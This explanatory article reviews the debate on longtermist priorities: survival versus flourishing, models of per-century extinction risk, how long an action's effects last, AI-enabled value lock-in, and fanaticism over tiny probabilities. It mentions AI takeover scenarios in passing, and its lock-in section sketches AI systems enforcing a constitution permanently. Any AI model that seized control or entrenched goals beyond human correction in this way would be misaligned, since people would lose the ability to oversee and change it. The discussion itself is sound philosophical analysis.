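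MacAskill and Trammell offer a counter-argument of their own. We don't know how much a computer of a given size could achieve with the best possible software. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerous more quickly, raising the risk of a takeover. But such efficient software would also let a good civilisation create more value with its resources, so worlds that need saving from AI might have more to gain. They think the original argument is stronger on balance, but call this debatable. The fall from 10% to 1.9% comes from invented figures, and a weaker link between risk and quality would produce a smaller fall. For example, if the risks were 15% and 25% instead of 2% and 38%, the expected F of a saved world would be about 7.8%.

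### Why the larger problem may not be the better one to work on

A problem can be enormous and still be a poor use of money, if money does little to solve it or if many others are already paying for the most useful work. One common way to compare problems is to multiply three factors:

value per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the value of solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources.

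Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on survival and $20 million on flourishing. An extra $1 million increases the first budget by 0.1% and the second by 5%, so flourishing is fifty times more neglected. If its scale is also 36 times greater, an extra dollar does more good spent on flourishing than on survival, unless flourishing is at least 1,800 times less tractable.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel out. If its scale is also about 100 times greater, work on flourishing would be about 100 times more valuable per dollar. They conclude only that such work is at least comparable in value to work on survival, which seems wise given how rough the guesses are. If flourishing is instead only 1.9 times greater in scale, 10 times more neglected and 100 times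 less tractable, work on survival is about five times more valuable per dollar.

MacAskill and Trammell argue that improving the quality of the future is more neglected than ensuring survival, because most people badly want to avoid dying, whereas few care whether people thousands of years from now make a subtle moral mistake. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, based on how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. At that rate, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or well over $1 trillion in total. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect spending to rise as the dangers become more obvious.

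Several participants in Tremlett's symposium were sceptical of that calculation. Governments use the figure to choose between ordinary safety projects, and they apply it inconsistently: they spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and might spend more still to free a few hostages. Survival could also remain neglected, even though nearly everyone cares about it, if each AI company believes its rivals will go ahead anyway.

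People's lack of interest in flourishing leaves it neglected and also makes it harder to improve. Someone trying to reduce the risk of extinction can point out a danger to people who already want to avoid it, but an advocate of legal protection for digital minds may first have to persuade people to care, and then to give something up. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or pay for alignment research without anyone else's agreement, while rules for digital rights or distant galaxies would probably require legislation, and perhaps international treaties.

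Another difficulty is that many of these decisions will come only after AI is very advanced, when far more AI labour will be available to work on them, and people working now may prepare for the wrong problems. MacAskill and Trammell think work on some of these issues can be worthwhile even if this lowers its expected value by 90%. They also acknowledge that a new field takes years to develop and that superintelligence might arrive first. They think the most neglected work looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away.

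A commenter on Forethought's newsletter raised the related objection that work on flourishing can wait. One reply called the objection "generally overstated" and accepted it only if the lack of urgency means that enough people will do the work later. Some choices that look distant may also depend on earlier ones. For example, governments will have to decide who may mine asteroids before anyone can claim another star system, and the rules for asteroids could become a precedent for star systems.

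There is also a general reason to expect limited differences in tractability. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original resources. For a problem ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves the whole problem, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. MacAskill and Trammell infer that most problems that look at all tractable fall within about a hundredfold range. But that excludes problems we can't affect at all, and some attempts to shape the far future may be aimed at such problems.

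They find history more persuasive. When there was almost nowhere to work on AI takeover or donate to, they doubted that anyone could do much about it. Research and new organisations then made the problem more tractable, and they expect flourishing to become more tractable in the same way. This is a reason to explore the field, but the comparison is selective because it leaves out fields that attracted similar hopes but where nobody found anything useful to do.

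If each doubling of resources solves a fixed fraction of a problem, the best plan is usually to fund both survival and flourishing, each in proportion to its scale multiplied by its tractability. If flourishing had 100 times the scale of survival and one-fiftieth of the tractability, it should get two-thirds of the money. At that split, an extra dollar would do equal good in either area.

Attention already appears to be shifting. MacAskill, in the discussion of Hutchinson's (2026) essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, reported a survey of 16 attendees at a summit on existential security that February. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, just ahead of misaligned AI, and put biological risks fifth. The sample is tiny and probably unrepresentative. MacAskill also estimated that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times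 as much money and labour from these communities as preventing extreme concentrations of power.

### Critics who still put survival first

Some of the disagreement is about which problems count as threats to survival. In the two-factor model, an AI that takes over and creates a worthless future reduces S, even if it lets some humans live. Participants in *Discussion Thread* (2025) debated whether to prioritise preventing extinction or increasing the value of the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt favoured increasing its value, partly because he counts most work on AI risk as doing that rather than preventing extinction. A supporter of Maxipok could fund the same work as existential risk reduction.

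This also explains why two of MacAskill's estimates look inconsistent. In reply to Hutchinson, he gave a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. His estimate of the chance of not surviving is higher, at up to 20%, because it includes takeovers by AI systems that would spread through space themselves. He also gave a more than 50% chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, but a lower chance of one whose effects we could predict.

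Others object that surviving one century isn't enough. They want existential security, a lasting reduction of risk to a very low level. MacAskill replies that later risks reduce the value of raising S and the value of raising F by the same proportion, since L multiplies both. This reply settles the comparison only if nobody can change L. With an S of 0.8, an F of 0.1 and an L of 0.5, removing this century's risk adds 0.01, while raising L to 1 adds 0.04. The conclusion about the world government can change too. If the 1% risk recurred every century, the chance of avoiding extinction for six centuries without a world government would be about 94%, so accepting a permanent 5% loss of value would be slightly better.

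MacAskill thinks that efforts to raise L, such as making human decisions wiser, would look more like work on flourishing than on survival. One commenter suggested settling other planets instead, so that a single disaster couldn't kill everyone. Another expected F to be higher in a world that achieved existential security, since achieving it would take a great deal of cooperation. That would work against the selection effect, unless the security came from a surveillance state.

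People can also favour survival for reasons the model leaves out. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally support preventing catastrophes. Someone who thinks the two kinds of work are about equally valuable for the far future could reasonably choose work on survival because it also protects the eight billion people alive now.

Hutchinson favours work against extinction mainly because human extinction would clearly affect the future forever, whereas the effects of most other things people do fade within years or centuries. She now gives higher priority than she once did to risks that wouldn't kill everyone, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, but she isn't sure they are comparable in importance to extinction. She also worries that she changed her view partly because other people changed theirs.

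In Tremlett's symposium, Andreas Mogensen likewise said that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions are much more likely to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

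## Estimating how long an action's effects last

Mogensen's doubt about work on values and institutions also applies to preventing extinction. An action affects the far future only if no later event erases its effect. If we prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, but a war kills everyone fifty years later, humanity has survived only fifty years longer.

An effect also matters less if the same thing would soon have happened without us. Suppose we win legal protection for digital minds in 2040, and it lasts a million years. If other campaigners would have won it in 2060 anyway, we have gained only twenty years of protection. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney lists four conditions for making a valuable and lasting difference. The state we aim for must be better than the alternative, we must be able to make it more likely, it must last once we reach it, and the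 alternative must be one that would have lasted too.

### If the risk never changes

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has value v, each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

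This comes to 4 centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20%, and 99 if it is 1%.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they are. If humanity survives this century, it gains v and then faces the same prospects as before, so surviving is worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. We have raised the chance of surviving by fr, so we gain

fr × v/r = fv

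The gain does not depend on the risk r. Removing all of this century's risk adds the value of one century, whether the risk is 1% and the value of the future rises from 99 centuries to 100, or the risk is 20% and it rises from 4 to 5. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel. If we instead remove one percentage point of risk, the gain is 0.01v/r, where v is the value of one century. That is one century if the risk is 1%, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

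This is a problem for people who believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In this model, a project that cuts this century's risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of a century. With eight billion people alive, that is less than one year of one person's life.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model, such as making later centuries more valuable, as they might be if the population grows. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

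| Value of the i-th century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| i × v | 0.5 | 50 |
| i² × v | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| i³ × v | 60.5 | 75 million |

Growth makes an enormous difference if the risk is low. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity probably won't last long enough to benefit much from it. At that level, a small reduction in risk doesn't help much even if it is permanent. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century adds about half a century to humanity's expected future, while cutting it by nine-tenths adds 45 centuries.

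### The time of perils

People who think the risk is high now can still place an enormous value on reducing it if they expect it to fall soon. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last another 10,000 centuries, so removing this century's risk adds 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 centuries to its expected future. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, removing this century's risk would add one century.

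The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, and the risk is q per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term covers the dangerous period and never exceeds fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of the safe period. With a 20% risk during the dangerous period, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains the following numbers of centuries:

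| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty such centuries, so making one of them safer barely improves its chance of reaching the safe period.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how quickly that would happen or how much it would reduce the risk. Greater international unity, for instance, might lead governments to consider the whole world's interest in survival. The government of a country with 5% of the world's population would then take twenty times as many people into account, but a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a two-thousandfold reduction.

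Thorstad finds an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more promising. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption increases the risk of extinction and spending on safety reduces it. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from extinction, so they should move workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. However, people who think the risk is high mostly worry about AI and engineered diseases, where the danger comes more from new technology than from consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Even if moving resources into safety would work, countries may not spend enough on it, since each would prefer others to pay.

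Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. A colony on Mars might not be safe from an engineered disease or a hostile superintelligence. Settlements around other stars would be safer because of the distances between them, but they are thousands of years away.

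Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the time of perils, perhaps by giving a single authority enough power to control every other risk. This is a large omission because AI could do this within decades, sooner than distant star systems could offer protection.

Tarsney notes that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us today, so our descendants may face new ones even after dealing with ours. But if humanity survives another thousand years, that will be some evidence that the dangers are not extreme.

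One can defend work on survival without being confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the risk drops to 0.01% per century after this century and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing this century's risk then gains 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 21 centuries. That is far more than the one century gained if the risk is certain to stay at 20%, but nearly all of it comes from a possibility to which we assign only a 1% chance.

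### Other corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that common estimates also mishandle repeated risks, unrelated risks and population.

One of Bostrom's estimates assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, for a total of 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. But all those people will live only if humanity survives ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of that, humanity must keep the average risk below about two in a million per century. Thorstad points out that many longtermists put this century's risk about a hundred thousand times higher.

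Bostrom's multiplication is correct if 10¹⁶ is the expected number of lives after allowing for later risks. That would require an even larger population or a longer possible future. Later risks would also have to be very low, and we can't make future generations keep them low. A single century with a 10% risk is roughly as dangerous as 100,000 centuries with a one-in-a-million risk each.

Thorstad's second correction concerns Millett and Snyder-Beattie's most favourable estimate, that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would save a year of life for about 13 cents. They assumed a 2% chance per century that a biological catastrophe would end humanity's future, but left out the chance that something else ends it first. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life, even if the spending makes every future century safer from biological catastrophes. If it protects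 only this century, the cost is $250, compared with about $100 at the best health charities.

Lower background risk makes the project more cost-effective. If the total risk is 1% per century and half of it is biological, protecting only this century costs $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad concludes that people who emphasise how dangerous the world is may weaken their own case for reducing any one danger.

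The remaining correction is to the number of future people. Longtermists often calculate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, but birth rates have fallen in rich countries even though those countries could support many more. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save at most about 300 lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

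Optimists reply that groups with high birth rates will make up a growing share of the population, or that technology will make it easier to raise children. Thorstad answers that birth rates are also falling in those groups, that children don't always share their parents' enthusiasm for large families, and that washing machines and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far. These are reasons to think a reversal less likely, but they can't rule one out over thousands of years. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the 5 × 10¹⁶ future people in one of MacAskill's estimates would add 5 × 10¹³ to the expected number, over a thousand times as many as in the projection. Thorstad also accepts that digital minds might expand much more readily than humans if their designers made them want to.

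### Events that cancel an effect

Tarsney's models allow for a wider range of later events. He uses them to compare spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would add about 10,000 healthy years of life, with spending it to raise the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years.

If this second project succeeds, its effect lasts until some event cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation we saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from space. Once either event happens, what exists no longer depends on whether we saved humanity. If such events occur at a constant rate of c per year, the probability that the effect lasts at least t years is e^(−ct), and it lasts 1/c years on average.

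Suppose humanity stays on Earth and produces v of value each year. If the project raises the probability of survival by p, its expected value is

p × v × ∫ e^(−ct) dt ≈ pv/c

Tarsney sets v at 6 billion healthy years of life per year and chooses a deliberately low p. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, the probability of surviving those years would rise by only one percentage point. Humanity works about 10¹⁶ hours in a thousand years, and $1 million buys about 20,000 of them, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The project gains 0.00012 healthy years of life for each year its effect lasts. To beat public health, the effect must last about 83 million years on average, so c must be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

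In Tarsney's other model, humanity starts settling space in a thousand years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people. The volume of settled space grows with the cube of time, so longer-lasting effects become far more valuable. In this model, the project beats public health if c is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century.

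The table gives the value of the survival project as a multiple of the value of public health.

| Rate of cancelling events | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Thorstad thinks the assumed speed is too high, because settlers would have little reason to leave a new planet until it became crowded. If they stay for a thousand years and then travel five light-years to the next star, they spread at only 0.5% of the speed of light. At that speed, the survival project has the higher expected value only if the rate of cancelling events is below about 0.15% per century.

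Other assumptions favor the survival project. If $1 million raises the probability of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually holds a hundred times as much value as it does today, the project has the higher expected value as long as c is below 0.6% per year, even if humanity never settles another star.

Tarsney also asks what happens if we are unsure about these numbers. Suppose we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that c is at most one in a million per year. The survival project is then at least 47 times as valuable as public health. If we add a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround each star with computers running 10²⁵ happy minds, it becomes more than a hundred billion times as valuable.

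Nearly all of that last figure comes from the case where three unlikely assumptions all hold, which has a probability of 10⁻¹². Even then, the money has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing extinction, so the overall probability is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Someone who puts p at one in ten million, and thinks the favourable assumptions are more likely than not, relies on much more likely possibilities. Tarsney concludes that, for others, the case for longtermism may depend on accepting fanaticism.

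### How much the answer varies

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán tests a wider range of assumptions. The study combines four paths for extinction risk with five for the value of each year, and varies how long an action keeps the risk down. In every case, the action cuts the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level. The table gives the gain as a length of time in a world like today's.

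| How long the risk stays lower | Constant risk, constant value | Time of perils, constant value | Time of perils, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 hours | 3 days | 55,000 years |
| 50 years | 1.7 days | 32 days | 550,000 years |
| 500 years | 11 days | 76 days | 1.3 million years |

The assumption about growth matters most. In a time-of-perils scenario, switching from constant value to cubic growth multiplies the gain by about six million. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers the gain by only about a fifth in the cases shown.

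Keeping the risk down for 50 years instead of 5 is worth about ten times as much. Extending this to 500 years adds much less in a time of perils, because most of the danger has passed by then. (Even a five-year reduction can have an effect that lasts a million years, if humanity would otherwise have died out in those five years.)

Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce the risk for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have done something similar by then. The study doesn't test this hypothesis against historical cases.

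### How values and institutions could become permanent

Tarsney expects changes to values and institutions to fade faster than the effects of preventing extinction, because later generations can undo them or would have made them anyway. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could, within our lifetimes, make such changes last longer.

The essay uses a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if we are notably uncertain before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature doesn't have to stay the same. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but which country had won could still affect everything that followed.

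Suppose a dominant power wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, then puts the AI in charge of military and police robots. It stores copies of the AI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

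This plan depends on being able to give an AI a precise goal and check that the AI has kept it. If the dominant power gets the goal wrong, it might lock in something it never wanted. Smaller powers could use the same method within their own borders, and two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them.

Death has also limited how long any one person's values could prevail. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind onto computers, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself indefinitely. People who do die could design successors who share their values. A future dictator might not need secret police if the population had been designed to sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might design new minds to share the moral views of their time, which would end any progress that depends on young people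 questioning their elders. People might also alter their own minds, for example so that they could never doubt their religion.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the first claims on space could also have lasting effects. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The attacker has to cross light-years and hit precise targets, while the defender can put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the first owners could keep their stars for as long as they liked. They might trade some, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original one.

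Fewer outside shocks would make any of these arrangements more stable. Better technology could help rulers foresee disasters, avoid mistakes and prevent rebellions. Once people have invented nearly every possible technology, no new one will upset the balance of power. A single world power would have no foreign rivals, and several powers could coexist permanently if none could successfully attack another.

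Short-lived events could also have long-lasting effects. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then develop AI that makes the regime permanent. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years. If it does, many of these mechanisms would arrive in quick succession.

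### Whether early influence would wash out

History gives little reason to expect anyone's plans to last. Tarsney finds it hard to name people who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead, though the founders of some dynasties and family fortunes may have done so. Some religions have lasted thousands of years, but that is still a small fraction of a million years. There is no good collection of forecasts made more than a century ahead that would show how quickly accuracy declines.

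Forethought replies that constant change in the past doesn't mean change will continue at the same rate. A ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in a slot. Similarly, lasting effects could follow a period of upheaval, but we must also be able to predict whether those effects will be good. Someone who nudges the table while the ball is moving may change where it lands without knowing which number will come up. Forethought accepts this requirement, so it looks for lasting effects whose expected value we can predict.

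Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and enforces its values. In the other, competition continues until the values best at surviving and spreading become the most common. The difference matters for anyone trying to improve the future, because a ruler's values may depend on who wins a particular struggle, whereas competition might produce the same values whatever we do now.

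Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in plausible, but in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* he called it a weak point in his case that this could be the most important century. He described his coverage of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied partly on informal notes by Riedel. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since given a much more detailed account of how AI could keep an institution stable, but nobody has tested such an institution for even a century.

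The value of a reform depends heavily on how stable it is. Suppose a reform makes the world 1% better for as long as it lasts, and civilisation lasts a million years on average. If the reform has a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, it lasts about a thousand years on average and gains the equivalent of ten years of civilisation, compared with 10,000 years if it is permanent.

Many people who think the effects of other actions fade over time believe that the effects of preventing extinction would last. MacAskill answers that if the species or aliens that might replace humanity would do just as well on average, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less than it first seems.

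The exception doesn't cover AI takeover either, since the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks preventing a takeover improves the far future must judge that a civilisation run by humans would be better than one run by that AI. They therefore can't dismiss all predictions about which civilisations would be better, although predicting the difference between two human governments may be much harder.

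MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

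## Where the expected value calculation breaks down

In one of Tarsney's calculations, nearly all the expected value of spending $1 million on human survival came from events with a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Someone who refuses to act on such a small chance needs a rule for refusing, and every rule philosophers have proposed has awkward results. The calculation can also fail because the sum is undefined, or because different but equally reasonable probabilities favor opposite choices.

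### Tiny chances of enormous value

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about the St Petersburg game for three centuries. We toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the nth toss, we win 2ⁿ units of value. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

This sum grows without limit, so by expected value the game is better than any fixed prize. Yet it pays 4 units or less three times out of four, and the chance of winning more than 1,000 is 1 in 512. The result depends on there being no largest prize. If prizes were capped at 2⁴⁰ units (about a trillion), the game would be worth only 41 units.

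Pascal's mugging requires only a single large prize. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, and Bostrom made it famous with a short dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* quotes the exchange in which Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so by this calculation he should hand over the wallet.

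Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable. This works only if a promise ten times as large is always at least ten times less likely to come true. That may be reasonable for strangers who claim magical powers, but *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes a mugger who doesn't need any. This mugger wants a free pint in a pub and relies on the minuscule but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect the whole future of humanity.

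*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem extends well beyond expected value. In the paper's example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers another swap. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

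| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Suppose you will die tonight unless you use a ticket that guarantees you one more year of life. You can repeatedly swap your ticket for one that offers more years with a slightly lower probability. Each swap looks worth taking because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But after 50,000 swaps, you have given up a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. The same thing can happen if the tickets are for centuries of flourishing civilisation.

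Any way of ranking such prospects must have at least one of these features:

- Recklessness: for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

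If we aren't timid, we accept that a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in the probability of winning. We can then start with a sure thing and build a sequence of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but better overall because its prize is larger. A finite number of these steps can take us from certainty to any probability above zero, however small. By transitivity, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing.

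Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside intransitive rankings, though they think it is reasonable to find such rankings more credible in light of the paradox. The usual objection is that people with intransitive preferences can be exploited. If you prefer each ticket to the one before it, but prefer the first to the last, the devil can charge you to swap the last ticket for the first and then start again.

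Expected value is reckless when value has no upper limit, as on linear views, and timid when it has one.

### What fanaticism costs

If you hold a ticket for one St Petersburg game, you have no reason to swap it for a ticket for a second, independent game. But once you have played the first game, you will want to exchange your winnings for the second ticket, however much you won. You know this before you play, yet you still can't conclude that the second ticket is better. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless view leads to cases like this, given transitivity and the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

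Reckless views also lead to an obsession with infinite value. If some enormous finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite prize makes it worth taking too, so any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build a utopia or to keep searching for a way to achieve infinite value. If they were fanatical, they would probably keep searching forever, even as they grew more certain of failure.

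At present this might not change what we should do, because whatever helps civilisation survive and flourish probably also gives us the best chance of achieving any infinite good. But it would change our reasons, so that the main reason to prevent climate change, for example, might be that future people could then discover how to create infinite value.

Absolute moral rules raise a related difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how someone who thinks killing an innocent person is always wrong should judge an act that carries a minuscule risk of doing so. If we treat the killing as infinitely bad, so that no benefit can justify it, then no benefit can justify the risk either. We could then hardly ever drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

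### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept these drawbacks because the alternatives are worse. In its central example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, and Wilkinson considers it the better option even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

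Wilkinson gives little weight to the intuition that this is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. These studies show that intuition can go wrong by ignoring risks of about 1%, but they are weaker evidence about chances of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

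The better arguments concern what it takes to avoid fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We can alter it so that a winning ticket has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. That is surely an improvement. We then keep altering it, each time multiplying the larger prize by ten and taking one life off the smaller prize. After 1,000 alterations the smaller prize is gone, and the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. If every alteration was an improvement, this ticket is better than the original. Someone who thinks no number of lives can make up for the fall from 10% to 9.9% has to say which alteration was not an improvement.

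Wilkinson also presents a dilemma about scale. If we reject fanaticism, some sure benefit, say saving 1,000 lives, is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. If the same isn't true of all smaller sure benefits, some prize at those odds may be better than saving one life for certain. But the gamble stops being better when we multiply both payoffs by 1,000, even though their ratio stays the same. If it is true of all smaller benefits, there are two almost equal probabilities, perhaps 1% and 1.0000001%, such that no prize at the lower one is better than the most trivial benefit at the higher one.

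Someone who holds that value is bounded can let scale matter, because on that view 1,000 times as many lives are not 1,000 times as valuable. Wilkinson assumes the total view, on which they are. The dilemma is therefore much harder for people who accept the total view and want to avoid fanaticism by changing how they treat risk.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

One proposed change to expected value reasoning is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter in 1714. The simplest version fails because we can describe any outcome in enough detail to make it improbable. Human extinction this century may have a probability of several per cent, but the probability that it happens in any particular minute is close to zero. If we considered each minute separately, we could treat every one of these probabilities as zero and so ignore the whole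 risk.

Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version. We rank each option's outcomes from worst to best, set aside a small share of the probability at each end, and compare the averages of what remains, using the parts we set aside only to break ties. The result no longer depends on how finely we describe outcomes, but it still depends on the threshold we choose for how much probability to set aside. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. Nor is it much more sensible to take a long shot because its probability is just above the threshold rather than just below.

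For existential risk, the result depends heavily on which probability we compare with the threshold. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid survey has a chance of about 3 in a trillion of preventing extinction. If we ignore differences that small, we should ignore the survey, along with almost anything one donor could do. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, however, we compare the probabilities of outcomes with the threshold. Extinction from all causes is too likely to ignore, so a reduction of 3 in a trillion counts in full. But with a threshold of 0.1%, we would ignore the 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way and the 10³² expected lives that come with it. Preventing extinction would still be worth something, but perhaps no more than other good causes.

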